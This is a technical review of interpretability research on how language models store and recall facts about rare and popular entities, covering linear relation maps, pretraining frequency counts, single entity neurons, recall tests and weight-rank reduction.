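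Even a clear difference in depth would not show where a fact is stored. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) searched for the smallest set of layers that an entity's representation must pass through for the model to recall a fact about it. These sets often skipped layers, and the model could recall the same fact through alternative routes that were longer and deeper than its normal one. If a fact about a popular entity appears at layer 15 and one about an obscure entity at layer 25, the model may store them in different places, or it may have an early route to the popular entity's fact and only a late route to the obscure one's.

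## Counting the training data: linear relation maps in OLMo and GPT-J

Page views and general word counts are only indirect estimates of how often a fact appeared in a model's training data. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted the occurrences directly. They used OLMo-7B and OLMo-1B, trained on the Dolma collection, and GPT-J, trained on the Pile, because the training text of all three models is public. They then tested whether the counts predict when a linear formula can replace most of the model's computation between a subject and its answer.

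### One map per relation

The formula comes from Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. Let s be the hidden state at the last subject token in a middle layer, and o the final state from which the model reads off the object's first token. For a fixed relation, such as "plays the instrument", the network turns s into o by some complicated function F. A linear relation map (their term is linear relational embedding) replaces F with

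o ≈ β·W·s + b

where W is a matrix, b is an offset vector and β is a single number. The map stays the same for every subject of the relation. To find W and b, the researchers take eight example facts and compute the Jacobian J for each one, a table of how strongly each number in o responds to a small change in each number in s. Then

W = mean of J(i)

b = mean of [F(s(i)) − J(i)·s(i)]

If each vector were a single number, this map would be the tangent line from school calculus. If the network turns 2 into 5, and its output rises there by 3 per unit of input, the map is 3s − 1 and predicts 11 for an input of 4. The prediction is accurate only if F is nearly straight. In practice W underestimates how much the output changes, so β (2.25 for GPT-J) makes the map steeper.

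Two scores measure a map's quality. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model have the same top token. Causality tests the map in reverse. If the model says that Miles Davis plays the trumpet and Cat Stevens the guitar, the researcher calculates the change to Davis's state that should turn one answer into the other,

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

and adds it (using an approximate inverse, because small values in W would swamp an exact one). Causality is the share of such edits that make the model give the new answer. Merullo and colleagues prefer it because a model that says the same thing about nearly every subject, as models do early in training, is easy to imitate and earns a high faithfulness score. Their version seems to be looser than the original, since they report a separate "hard" causality that requires the new answer to be the model's top prediction.

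In GPT-J, Hernandez and colleagues found linear maps with a faithfulness above 60% for almost half of 47 relations. For company CEOs, no linear method got above 6%, although GPT-J named the CEOs of 69 companies correctly. Hernandez and colleagues suggested that a relation with so many possible answers may need a more complicated computation. Merullo and colleagues suspected that frequency in the training data explained the difference between relations.

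### Counting names in training batches

The frequency study covers 25 factual relations with 10,488 different subjects and objects. A model is trained on sequences of fixed length, and a long document may be split across several of them, so two names in the same document may never appear in the same sequence. The researchers therefore rebuilt OLMo's training batches and counted a co-occurrence whenever a subject and its object appeared in the same sequence. Searching about 2 trillion tokens took about a day on 900 processors. Because the batches are in order, the researchers could also count how often each pair had appeared by each of eight checkpoints (copies of the model saved from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens into training).

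The counts for GPT-J come from WIMBD (What's In My Big Data), a search tool that counts co-occurrences within whole documents, because the model's training batches could not be rebuilt. For OLMo, the WIMBD counts and the batch counts correlated at 0.99. The batch counts rose by only 0.94 for each co-occurrence in WIMBD, because WIMBD includes pairs that the model never saw in one sequence.

This check covers the unit of counting, but both tools match strings and so make the same mistakes about names. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) measured those mistakes on English Wikipedia. They labelled entity mentions using hyperlinks, a program that links names to entities and another that resolves phrases such as "the team". Searching by label found more correct mentions than string search for 66% to 80% of 1,000 test entities, depending on the type of string search. Even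 in long result lists, a language model judged over 97% of the label-based matches correct, compared with 84% for exact names and 27% for a search that ignored capitals and included aliases. A string count can therefore overstate how often an obscure person with a famous namesake is mentioned.

Even when a co-occurrence is correctly identified, the text may not state the fact. A passage can mention Princess Diana and Prince William without saying that she was his mother. Merullo and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that co-occurrence is a good approximation for factual relations, but they are more cautious about commonsense relations, where the correlation with causality was only 0.42.

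### Frequent relations have better maps

Across relations, causality correlated more strongly with average co-occurrence (0.82) than with subject counts (0.66) or object counts (0.59). Average causality exceeded 0.9 once a relation's average co-occurrence passed about 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. Some relations below these thresholds also had good maps. The threshold was higher for the smaller OLMo than for the larger one, but three models are too few to establish an effect of size.

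Relations that had passed the threshold by the first checkpoint, after 2% of OLMo-7B's training, were already very likely to have good maps. This is evidence that linear structure is not simply a product of long training. It helps less in separating the effect of frequency from that of the kind of relation, because the relations that pass the threshold early are by definition those written about most.

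Models are also most accurate on frequent relations. Causality correlated at 0.74 with accuracy on prompts containing five solved examples, and in the final model the two scores differed by 11 percentage points on average. Accuracy was far above causality for two relations, both infrequent. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but causality for that relation was only 44%. A star and its constellation co-occurred about 21 times on average in the full training text. The other relation links products to companies.

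Merullo and colleagues then tried to predict the counts from the maps. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on the map scores together with the model's accuracy and the probability it gave the correct answer. They tested the forest on relations left out of its training data and counted a prediction as right if it was within a factor of ten of the true count. For object counts in OLMo-7B, it was right about 70% of the time, some 30 points better than without the map scores. Its typical error was a factor of about 8 instead of 67.

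The next test applied a regression fitted on one model to the other, whose training counts it had never seen.

| Features used | Objects, OLMo to GPT-J | Objects, GPT-J to OLMo | Co-occurrences, OLMo to GPT-J | Co-occurrences, GPT-J to OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map scores | 65% | 49% | 76% | 68% |
| Probability and accuracy | 42% | 41% | 66% | 60% |
| Always guess the mean | 31% | 41% | 57% | 67% |

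The map scores clearly help predict object counts in GPT-J, but for co-occurrence counts in OLMo they do no better than guessing the mean, even though co-occurrence was the count most closely related to causality. The researchers point out that co-occurrence counts cluster around their mean, which makes that guess hard to beat. Another possible explanation, which the errors give some support, is that causality tracks co-occurrence more closely across relations than across individual facts. Princess Diana occurs 27,094 times in the GPT-J data, but the regression estimated 5,826 from the fact about Prince William's mother and 131 from the same fact about Prince Harry.

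### When no map turns up for rare facts

If a researcher fits linear maps to famous and obscure subjects and finds a good map only for the famous ones, the difference could come from the method. The result of the frequency study is what one would expect if the method works best on frequent relations. The researcher's finding would therefore not establish that the model stores the obscure facts in some other part of the network, or that it doesn't store them at all.

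A model can know a fact without representing it linearly, as the constellation and CEO examples indicate. The 2026 study *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* also describes relations that a model recalls equally well although only some are linearly readable. Across 11 models and 70 relations, linear readability before fine-tuning predicted how well the model extended a new relation built on the old one to subjects it had not been trained on. Linear readability therefore provides information that accuracy does not, but its absence is poor evidence that a model doesn't know a fact.

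The map may also fail because eight examples are too few to estimate it. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained linear probes on far more data per relation. On facts that each model already knew, the probes ranked the correct token first 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always giving the most common answer. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe to match the model's answer probabilities and found linear structure that the Jacobian method had missed. That study mostly covered properties of sentences, such as tense, and its results varied with the model, the layer and the wording.

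Neither study compares rare with frequent facts, so it is unclear whether a better probe would recover the rare ones. Hernandez and colleagues avoided trained probes because, with enough data, a probe can learn the task itself, and its success is then only weak evidence about the model.

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence at the level of single facts. The researchers chose 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and for which OLMo-3-7B knew both cities. The linear map for capitals reproduced only 12 of the 22 answers. It got 7 of the 9 countries in the original dataset but only 5 of the 13 that the researchers had added, which are rarer in text. For Ivory Coast and Morocco it produced Paris. The model answered every question correctly, so missing knowledge cannot explain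 the gap. But with so few countries the gap could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.10), and the researchers do not report counts for the individual countries.

### What else differs between relations

Merullo and colleagues say their evidence is correlational. Showing that frequency causes linear structure would require retraining models on data with altered counts, which they did not have the resources to do.

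Averaging co-occurrence counts over a relation also hides how much they vary between facts. If a relation has 100 facts, and the subject and object co-occur 100,000 times for one fact but only 10 times for each of the others, the mean is about 1,010. That passes the threshold for OLMo-7B, although 99 of the facts are rare. The threshold of 1,000 co-occurrences therefore doesn't show how many a single fact needs.

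A map can match the model more easily when a relation has only a few possible answers. In Rohweder and colleagues' data, the model's first token for where a person had studied was "University" for 54 of 91 people. A map that returned "University" for everyone would agree with the model 59% of the time, which is the faithfulness they report for that relation. Two relations about presidents, which ask for a year, initially scored 100% because both the model and the map were predicting the space before the number. Once the researchers moved the space into the prompt, the scores dropped to 74% and 79%. These are problems with faithfulness, and causality may be less affected by them, but single-token scoring affects both measures.

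The ranking of the three counts is also less certain than it looks. If the 0.82 correlation comes from 25 independent relations, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.63 to 0.92, which includes the 0.66 for subject counts. Rohweder and colleagues found a different order in OLMo-3-7B, where faithfulness correlated at 0.57 with object counts, 0.46 with co-occurrence and 0.14 with subject counts. They used 28 relations, rank correlations and document-level counts, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Subject counts were not the best predictor in either study, which matters for research on popularity because it usually sorts questions by subject. Gottesman and colleagues likewise found that their own models' accuracy on PopQA tracked the co-occurrence of subject and answer more closely than it tracked page views.

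### How well page views track real counts

Researchers who cannot count mentions in the training text usually rely on page views. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, compared the two measures. They indexed all 7.4 trillion tokens of OLMo 3's training data with infini-gram, a tool that counts any sequence of tokens in a corpus. The indexing took 16 machines a week. They drew 5,000 random Wikidata entities from each of five types (people, places, organizations, works of art and products), removed ambiguous aliases and counted how often the remaining aliases appeared. They then kept the 200 entities with the lowest counts and the 200 with the highest from each type.

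| Rank correlation of page views with training counts | All 400 | Lowest 200 | Highest 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Places | 0.83 | −0.02 | 0.70 |
| Organizations | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Art | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Products | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.41 |

Mozafari and colleagues take the overall figure as proof that counts and page views are strongly related. Much of it comes from leaving out the middle. Imagine a score that places all 200 frequent entities above all 200 rare ones and otherwise ranks them at random. The gap between the groups alone then accounts for

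100² / (400² / 12) = 0.75

of the variance in the ranks, and the expected rank correlation is also 0.75. The observed average of 0.76 is thus about what page views would achieve if they could tell famous entities from obscure ones and do little else.

Other comparisons give very different correlations. *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.81 between popularity and counts in the Pile for 525 concepts. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.35 between page views and name counts in 200,000 Wikipedia articles, a sample so small that the counts for rare names are noisy. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) reports an even lower correlation, 0.26, between counts in Dolma and the number of times an entity appears in Wikidata, another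 common stand-in for training-data frequency.

The model's own outputs can also stand in for training counts. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that the probability 22 models give to an entity's name, without any question around it, correlated with page views at 0.70 on average. Mozafari and colleagues had OLMo judge which of two entities was more popular. In the larger, 32-billion-parameter model, the resulting ranking correlated with training counts at 0.80 overall and 0.31 among the rarest entities, better than page views in both cases. But such a ranking also reflects what the model has learned, so controlling for it carries the same risk as matching on confidence.

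For studies such as PrISM, which only needs to separate subjects above and below 1,000 page views, page views are probably an adequate proxy for training counts in most cases. They are much riskier for finer divisions among obscure people or places, where they hardly track training counts. The relationship is weak there partly because counts in the lowest group span a narrow range, and the 200 rarest of 5,000 random Wikidata entities are probably more obscure than most subjects in PopQA. The study has no middle group, so it cannot show how popular an entity must be for page views to be useful.

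## Entity neurons found in a sample of popular entities

Linear maps and causal traces work with whole states, each a vector of thousands of numbers. A 2026 study instead looked for single MLP neurons tied to individual entities, so that Barack Obama would have one neuron and Paris another. The researchers call these neurons entity cells, after the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. They searched seven models, using 200 popular entities from PopQA.

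Earlier work gave little reason to expect such neurons. In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind studied how a model gets from an athlete's name to a sport. One idea they tested was that certain neurons detect a full name by combining its parts:

ReLU(is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so this neuron is active only when both names are present. It could supply every fact the model can recall about Michael Jordan. The team tested nine facts about him, setting each neuron in layers 2 to 6 to its average value, one at a time. If the same neurons supplied every fact, a neuron's effect on one fact should have correlated with its effect on the others. These correlations were very low, except between two facts whose answers were both years.

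### The stability score

The entity-cell search first runs 399 generic statements through the model to find each neuron's usual activation, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It then uses prompts of the form "The [attribute] of [entity]" and records the neuron's activation a at the entity's name. With ε = 0.000001 to avoid division by zero,

z = (a − μ) / (σ + ε)

stability = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z + ε)

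A neuron scores highly if it responds strongly to the entity's name and about equally across attributes. The highest-scoring neuron becomes the entity's candidate. The score does not compare the entity with other entities, so a neuron that responds to every city could also score highly. Evidence that a neuron is specific to one entity has to come from the later tests.

In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, 99% of the top neurons were in layers 0 to 5. The two exceptions were for "Power" and "Saw", titles that are also ordinary words. The way neurons are scored may partly explain this pattern. The attribute can only influence the name's state through attention, and little of that influence has built up in the lowest layers. Neurons there should therefore vary less between prompts, which raises their score. But this cannot fully explain the pattern, because only 16 of the top neurons were in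 layer 0, where the advantage should be greatest. In four models from other families, the same search found neurons that were generally deeper and more spread out.

The published settings give two prompts per entity, which is very few for estimating a standard deviation. A neuron that responds to an entity with z-values of 10 and 8 has a stability of 9² / 1 = 81, while an unrelated neuron with values of 1.00 and 1.01 scores about 202 because its two values happen to be close. With 18,944 neurons in each layer, there are many opportunities for such coincidences. They probably don't dominate the results, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a further-trained version of the model, had the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities. But when the response to an entity is weak, an unrelated neuron could easily rank first.

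### Reversing a neuron and setting it

The suppression test multiplies the candidate neuron's activation by a factor that falls in 20 steps from 1 (no change) to −3. Negative factors reverse the neuron's effect, which is a stronger intervention than switching it off. If the neuron is specific to Obama, suppressing it should make answers about him worse and leave answers about Donald Trump mostly unchanged. In Qwen2.5-7B, 131 of the 200 neurons passed this test and some automated sanity checks. One of those checks required the neuron to be in an early layer, so the location of the 131 is not independent evidence that entity neurons occur early.

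The other test asks whether the neuron can stand in for the name. The researchers replace the name in a question with "X" and set the hidden state there to the average state for entities. They then overwrite one neuron:

new value = m + α(v − m)

where m is the neuron's average over entities and v its value for the missing entity. At α = 1 the neuron has the value it would have had with the real name. Larger factors exaggerate the difference from the average.

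On 109 questions that the model answered correctly with the name in place, setting the right neuron succeeded in 69 cases (63.3%). The two controls, using the average state alone and setting another entity's neuron, each succeeded in two cases (1.8%).

The researchers tried nine values of α between 1 and 200 for each entity and reported the best, which they acknowledge may make the results look too good. Picking the best value is unlikely to explain a gap this large. A control with a 1.8% chance on each of nine independent tries would succeed at least once about 15% of the time. A neuron pushed to 200 times its usual difference from the average may also produce effects that it never has in normal use.

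A neuron can also pass the test without identifying the entity. The test mostly checks the first token of the answer, and a neuron that makes words associated with Japan more likely would help with "Tokyo" whatever the question was. Google DeepMind's nine-fact comparison for Michael Jordan would be a good check. An entity neuron should affect answers about his draft year as well as his sport, and each question should produce a different answer.

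### From 200 entities to 109 questions

The 63.3% success rate applies only to the questions that remained after three rounds of selection. The researchers began with 200 popular entities and kept the 131 whose neurons passed the suppression test. They asked the model two questions about each, and it answered 109 of the 262 correctly. The 69 successes therefore come from a starting pool of 400 questions, though most of the other 331 were exclusions, not failures.

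Each step favours well-known facts. Popularity determined the first sample. Suppression can reveal a loss only if the model already gives the right answer a noticeable probability, and the last step is a known-fact filter like the one in the 2022 tracing study. Even so, popularity does not guarantee a usable neuron, since California, China, Berlin and Mark Twain all failed the suppression test.

The researchers say that the clearest trends are for popular entities. In their appendices, they vary the model, the spelling and the script, but they don't test a rarer group. They also don't split the 200 entities by popularity, which would at least show whether success declines among the least popular in the sample.

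Some of the 200 entities also have names that are common words or numbers, such as "Up", "It", "Lost", "Cars" and "19", which complicates the search. The prompt "The origin of Up" does not make clear that "Up" is a film, so the search may find a neuron for the word rather than the film. The word appears very often in training data, and its frequency has little to do with how often people write about the film.

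### Weaker results in other models

The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 gave nearly the same result as the base model, with 123 neurons passing the suppression test. In the newer Qwen3-8B, the top neurons were again in early layers, but only 42 entities remained for the injection test, which sets a neuron's value at the placeholder. The correct neuron's lead over the controls was also smaller and less consistent. The Obama and Trump comparison was noisy in this model, so the researchers illustrated suppression with London and Paris, which gave a cleaner result.

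The other families did worse still:

| Model | Pass suppression, of 200 | Also pass injection | Same neuron for altered names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | Not given as a rate |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 30% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 40% |

The injection counts are numbers of entities, not questions, and allow up to five neurons per entity. An entity passes if the answer regains at least 30% of the probability it had with the real name, and if that percentage is at least 5 points higher than in either control. For Qwen2.5-7B, one neuron was enough for 74 of the 75 entities.

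Llama and Mistral have a neuron that passes both tests for five of 200 famous entities. The researchers suggest that differences in training data may explain why the effect is clearer in Qwen, but they did not measure those differences. OLMo has the best result outside the Qwen family, although suppressing its neurons also worsened its answers about the comparison entity.

### Identity or name

If these neurons represent an entity and not just its name, different names for the entity should lead to the same neuron. In Qwen2.5-7B, they often did. Most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama" led to his usual neuron. "FBI" and its full name shared a neuron, and so did versions of "Paris" written in several scripts.

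The published list of neurons is less favourable. Japan and the Empire of Japan share a neuron, though they might count as one country at different times. But Troy also shares a neuron with Helen of Troy, and Madrid with the football club Atlético de Madrid. In all three pairs the longer name ends with the shorter one, and the algorithm gives the last token of the name as an example of where to read the activation. The neuron shared by Troy and Helen passed the suppression test for the city but not for the woman, so the search may have found Troy's neuron for Helen simply because her name ends in "Troy".

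However, the neurons do not just detect a name's final word, since Mexico and New Mexico have different neurons. "Jesus" and "Jesus in Islam" also have different neurons, although both refer to the same person. These cases fit a neuron that recognizes a familiar name, including its common variants, better than one that represents a person or place under any description.

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, distinguish variability, where one entity has several names, from ambiguity, where several entities share a name. They could generally tell entities apart using the internal states of the five models they tested, but they examined whole states, not single neurons. The alias tests in the entity-cell study cover variability. Testing ambiguity would be more revealing, since a true entity neuron for Georgia the country should not respond to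 Georgia the state.

Fame may also make the alias tests easier to pass. The training text probably contains "Obama" in many spellings and "Paris" in many scripts, so the model could learn to connect them. Obscure names have fewer variants to learn from. However, a small misspelling can still affect a very famous name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found directions in a model's hidden states that indicate whether it recognizes an entity, and "Michael Joordan", with one extra letter, activated a direction for unknown entities.

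### What a rare-entity replication would have to show

The number of available neurons gives reason to doubt that every rare entity has its own. The first six layers of Qwen2.5-7B contain 6 × 18,944 = 113,664 MLP neurons, while English Wikipedia has about seven million articles. Gottesman and colleagues count 99.7% of Wikipedia's entities as middle or low frequency. The remaining 0.3% would be around 21,000 entities, few enough to have a neuron each. Most of the others would have to share neurons or depend on combinations of them.

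*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports a related frequency limit for the features that sparse autoencoders found in Claude 3 Sonnet. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of features and describes each hidden state with a few of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on its frequency in the training data, and larger dictionaries included rarer concepts. A concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of features in use. For the largest dictionary, which had about 12 million in use, this is roughly one in 12 million. These features are not neurons, and the limit may come from the autoencoder's training data instead of the model's. According to the study, several related features can still represent a concept that lacks its own.

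A failure to find a neuron for an obscure entity could therefore have three explanations, which predict different results:

| | Answer with the real name | Setting the top neuron | Setting the whole early-layer state |
|---|---|---|---|
| No single neuron | Correct | Little or no effect | Restores the answer |
| A weaker neuron | Correct | Small but repeatable rise | Restores the answer |
| Fact never learned | Wrong, or right by guessing | No specific effect | No recall to restore |

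A weaker neuron is easy to miss because it may rank below an unrelated one in stability or fall short of the 30% threshold. Using more prompts per entity would make the ranking more reliable, and reporting the size of each effect would show those below the threshold.

The largest practical problem for a replication with obscure entities is that the model hasn't learned many of the facts about them. LLaMA-3-8B was right only 5% of the time on the least popular subjects in Cheang and colleagues' data. At that rate, finding 109 questions it can answer would require testing about 2,200. The model may still recognize a subject when it answers incorrectly. Cheang and colleagues found that when a wrong answer depended strongly on the subject, the subject's hidden states were about as large as for correct answers. A replication should therefore test each entity on several facts and use the ones the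 model knows to look for the entity's neuron.

A neuron for an obscure person should count as a success only if it affects the model's recall of several facts about that person but not about a namesake, with α chosen on other entities. The comparison neuron should belong to someone of the same kind. Google DeepMind found a neuron that responded more to baseball players than to other athletes, and replacing its activation with its average made the model worse at identifying their sport. For a little-known player, a neuron like that could restore the answer "baseball" without identifying him.

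The rare entities could come from the 1,000 that Gottesman and colleagues sampled from PopQA across frequency levels. The popular entities would have to be tested again in the same model, because their failure rate on the suppression test was 35% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82% in OLMo-7B. Without that comparison, a high failure rate among rare entities would be weak evidence that rarity matters.

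## Rare facts that are stored but hard to retrieve

When tracing finds only a weak signal for a rare fact, the model may have stored the fact weakly, or it may have stored it well enough but failed to produce it from that prompt. A known-fact filter hides this difference because it discards every fact the model gets wrong, whatever the reason.

### Facts a model can complete but not answer

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate missing facts from inaccessible ones using only the models' answers. They drew 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles and tested 13 models, most of them commercial systems whose weights outsiders cannot inspect. Each model answered every question eight times. With g(q) for the share of correct answers to question q, leaving out answers that could not be graded, their two definitions are

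encoded: g(q) > 0.5 on at least one of two tests that include the source passage

known: g(q) > 0.5 on all four questions without the passage

The two encoding tests give the model the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears. In one, the model continues the text, and in the other, it answers a question placed at the end. Four other questions are asked without the passage, two wordings of a direct question and two of a reverse question. For the Scottish band Love and Money, the direct question asks which bassist formed it with three former members of Friends Again. The reverse question names the bassist, Bobby Paterson, and asks for the band.

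In the encoding tests, the model must answer without writing out any reasoning first, since it could otherwise infer the answer from other facts. For the questions without the passage, the researchers tested the model both with and without reasoning.

| Share of facts | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known with or without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
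| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| Gemma3-27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.9% | 10.5% | 14.6% |

To study popularity, they compared facts from the least-viewed 20% of pages with facts from the most-viewed 20%. These are the results for Gemini-3-Pro, with the last row calculated from the gains they report:

| | Least viewed | Most viewed | Gap |
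|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% | 5.0 points |
| Of those, known without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% | 21.3 points |
| Of those, known once reasoning is allowed | 83.4% | 95.9% | 12.5 points |

Multiplying the first two rows shows that the model both encoded and directly recalled 60% of the rare facts and 84% of the popular ones. If it had encoded the rare facts as often as the popular ones, the figure for rare facts would have been 63%. Encoding therefore accounts for about 3 points of the 24-point gap, and recall accounts for the rest. Because the model encoded nearly everything in both groups, restricting the comparison to encoded facts excludes few facts and can introduce little selection bias.

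The other frontier models followed the same pattern, with encoding gaps of a few points and recall gaps that often exceeded 25 points. The recall gap was substantially larger than the encoding gap in 10 of the 13 models. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma3 models, which had not encoded many of the rare facts.

Reasoning before answering helped most where direct recall was weakest, adding 20.1 points for Gemini-3-Pro's rare facts and 11.3 for its popular ones. Models trained to reason recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model reach a stored fact, since none of the questions requires multi-step deduction. They acknowledge that inferring an answer would also work better for encoded facts, because a model that lacks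 a fact may lack the related facts too. Reasoning did not narrow the popularity gap in the Gemma3 models, which are not trained to reason and had to be prompted to do so.

### How much of the gap comes from the tests

Encoding requires success on one test out of two, while knowing requires success on four out of four. This difference alone can make a small gap look large. Suppose that a model passes any single test with probability 0.95 for popular facts and 0.90 for rare ones, independently and with or without the passage:

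| | Rare | Popular | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes at least one of two | 99.0% | 99.8% | 0.8 points |
| Passes all four | 65.6% | 81.5% | 15.9 points |

In this invented example, retrieval is no harder without the passage, but the recall gap is about 20 times the encoding gap. In practice, a model's answers to different questions about the same fact are correlated, which weakens the effect. Comparing the pass rates for rare and popular facts on each test would show how much of the published gap remains.

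The reverse questions cause a second problem. The encoding tests always ask for the object, but the reverse questions ask for the subject, which is often the page's title and, for a little-viewed page, an obscure name. A model could complete the passage about an obscure band with a well-known city and still fail to name the band when given the city and other details. The fact would count as encoded but not known, although the model never showed that it could produce the band's name. Measuring the popularity gap separately for each question direction would address this.

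These objections affect the size of the popularity gap more than whether recall failures exist. GPT-5 answered both wordings of the direct question correctly for only 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, so it missed at least one wording for about 17% of them, even without counting the reverse questions.

Whether those failures are a problem of storage or retrieval depends partly on how the two terms are defined. The source passages average 116 words and give the model many cues besides the subject's name. A model may recall a weakly stored fact with that much help and fail without it. Calderon and colleagues repeated the analysis with a threshold of 0.99, which requires every gradable answer on an encoding test to be correct, and frontier models still encoded nearly all the facts. This makes lucky guesses an unlikely explanation, but the stricter threshold does not measure how strongly a model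 has stored a fact, because accuracy can reach 100% for both weakly and strongly stored facts when the passage supplies enough cues.

The study is purely behavioural, so it doesn't identify the layers involved. An experiment on Gemma3-27B, whose weights are public, could connect it to localization. For facts that the model can complete from the passage but cannot answer without it, a researcher would copy the hidden state at the last subject token from the successful run into the failed one. If the model then gave the right answer, the failed run's representation of the subject was probably missing something; otherwise, the problem would more likely lie in a later step. The copied state might also contain hints from the passage, so the experiment would need a control passage that discusses the same subject but doesn't help with the fact being tested.

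### Removing the small components of a weight matrix

An earlier study suggested that the obstacle to recalling rare facts might be in the last layers. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, found that deleting most of one weight matrix could make a model answer more questions correctly. Their method, LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), starts from the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple components:

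W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each component measures how far the incoming vector points in the direction v, multiplies that amount by σ, and adds the result to the output in the direction u. The components are ordered from largest σ to smallest, so keeping the first r gives the closest possible approximation to W with r components. LASER keeps the largest components of one chosen matrix and deletes the rest, without further training.

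The researchers searched over layers and amounts of reduction on 20% of each dataset and measured accuracy on the other 80%. For CounterFact, the best settings all used the first matrix of an MLP. Layers are numbered from 0.

| | Layer | Components kept | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 27 of 0–27 | 1% | 13.1% | 24.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 28 of 0–31 | 5% | 35.6% | 37.6% |
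| RoBERTa | 8 of 0–11 | 80% | 17.3% | 19.3% |

(For GPT-J, 1% of 4,096 components is about 40, but a caption in the paper says that 4 remain.)

The large gain is specific to GPT-J. In that model, reducing the MLPs in early layers hurt performance, but reductions began to help around layer 20. Large reductions to the attention matrices did little harm but brought little improvement. The best layer varied by task, and GPT-J's accuracy did not improve on HotPotQA, a set of questions with longer answers.

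Sharma and colleagues counted the passages in the Pile, GPT-J's training text, that mention both a fact's subject and its answer. The facts that GPT-J got right only after LASER's reduction tended to appear in few passages, and accuracy rose most for the rarest groups of facts. They describe LASER as removing noise that hides weakly learned facts.

Part of this pattern would arise even if LASER corrected the same share of errors on frequent and rare facts, because models get rare facts wrong more often, which leaves more errors to correct. Suppose a model initially gets 60% of frequent facts and 5% of rare ones right, and LASER corrects 15% of the errors in each group. Accuracy rises by 6 percentage points for frequent facts and about 14 for rare ones. Dividing each group's gain by its initial error rate would show whether LASER corrects a larger share of the errors on rare facts.

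Where LASER corrected the model's answer, the original prediction was usually a word such as "the" or "of". When Sharma and colleagues kept only the small components, the model produced either such words or wrong entities of the right type, such as another country. They suggest that the components encode conflicting answers, which combine into a generic word. A simpler possibility is that the right entity was already a strong candidate and LASER suppressed "the". An open-ended prompt can reasonably continue with "the", so some of the original errors may not have been failures of recall.

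The position of the effect supports the view that the facts were available before the final MLP. No attention follows the MLP in GPT-J's last layer, so the model has already finished moving information from the subject to the end of the prompt, and a change to that MLP can affect the next word only through the prompt's last token. For the repaired facts, the answer must have been present already or have come from the 1% of components that remained. A rare fact could therefore be stored normally at the subject and still produce a wrong answer because of processing at the last token. PrISM linked guesses to the late layers at the last token, but neither study tested whether the same components cause both the guesses and the repaired errors.

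### When removing components damages rare facts

A later study of weight removal found the opposite effect on relations that are probably rarer. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, edited OLMo-2 7B to stop it from reciting memorized passages. They ranked the components of its MLP matrices by curvature, which is how sharply the model's prediction error rises when the weights move in a given direction.

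Their method finds one set of directions vⱼ in the vectors that enter a matrix and another set uᵢ in the gradients at its output. It then rewrites the matrix as a sum over all pairs, with the coefficients

Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

and assigns each pair the curvature λᵢμⱼ. Here μⱼ measures how strongly inputs use direction vⱼ on average, and λᵢ how sensitive the error is to direction uᵢ on average. The edit keeps the pairs with the highest curvature until they make up 60% of the total and sets the other coefficients to zero. The researchers applied it to two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25.

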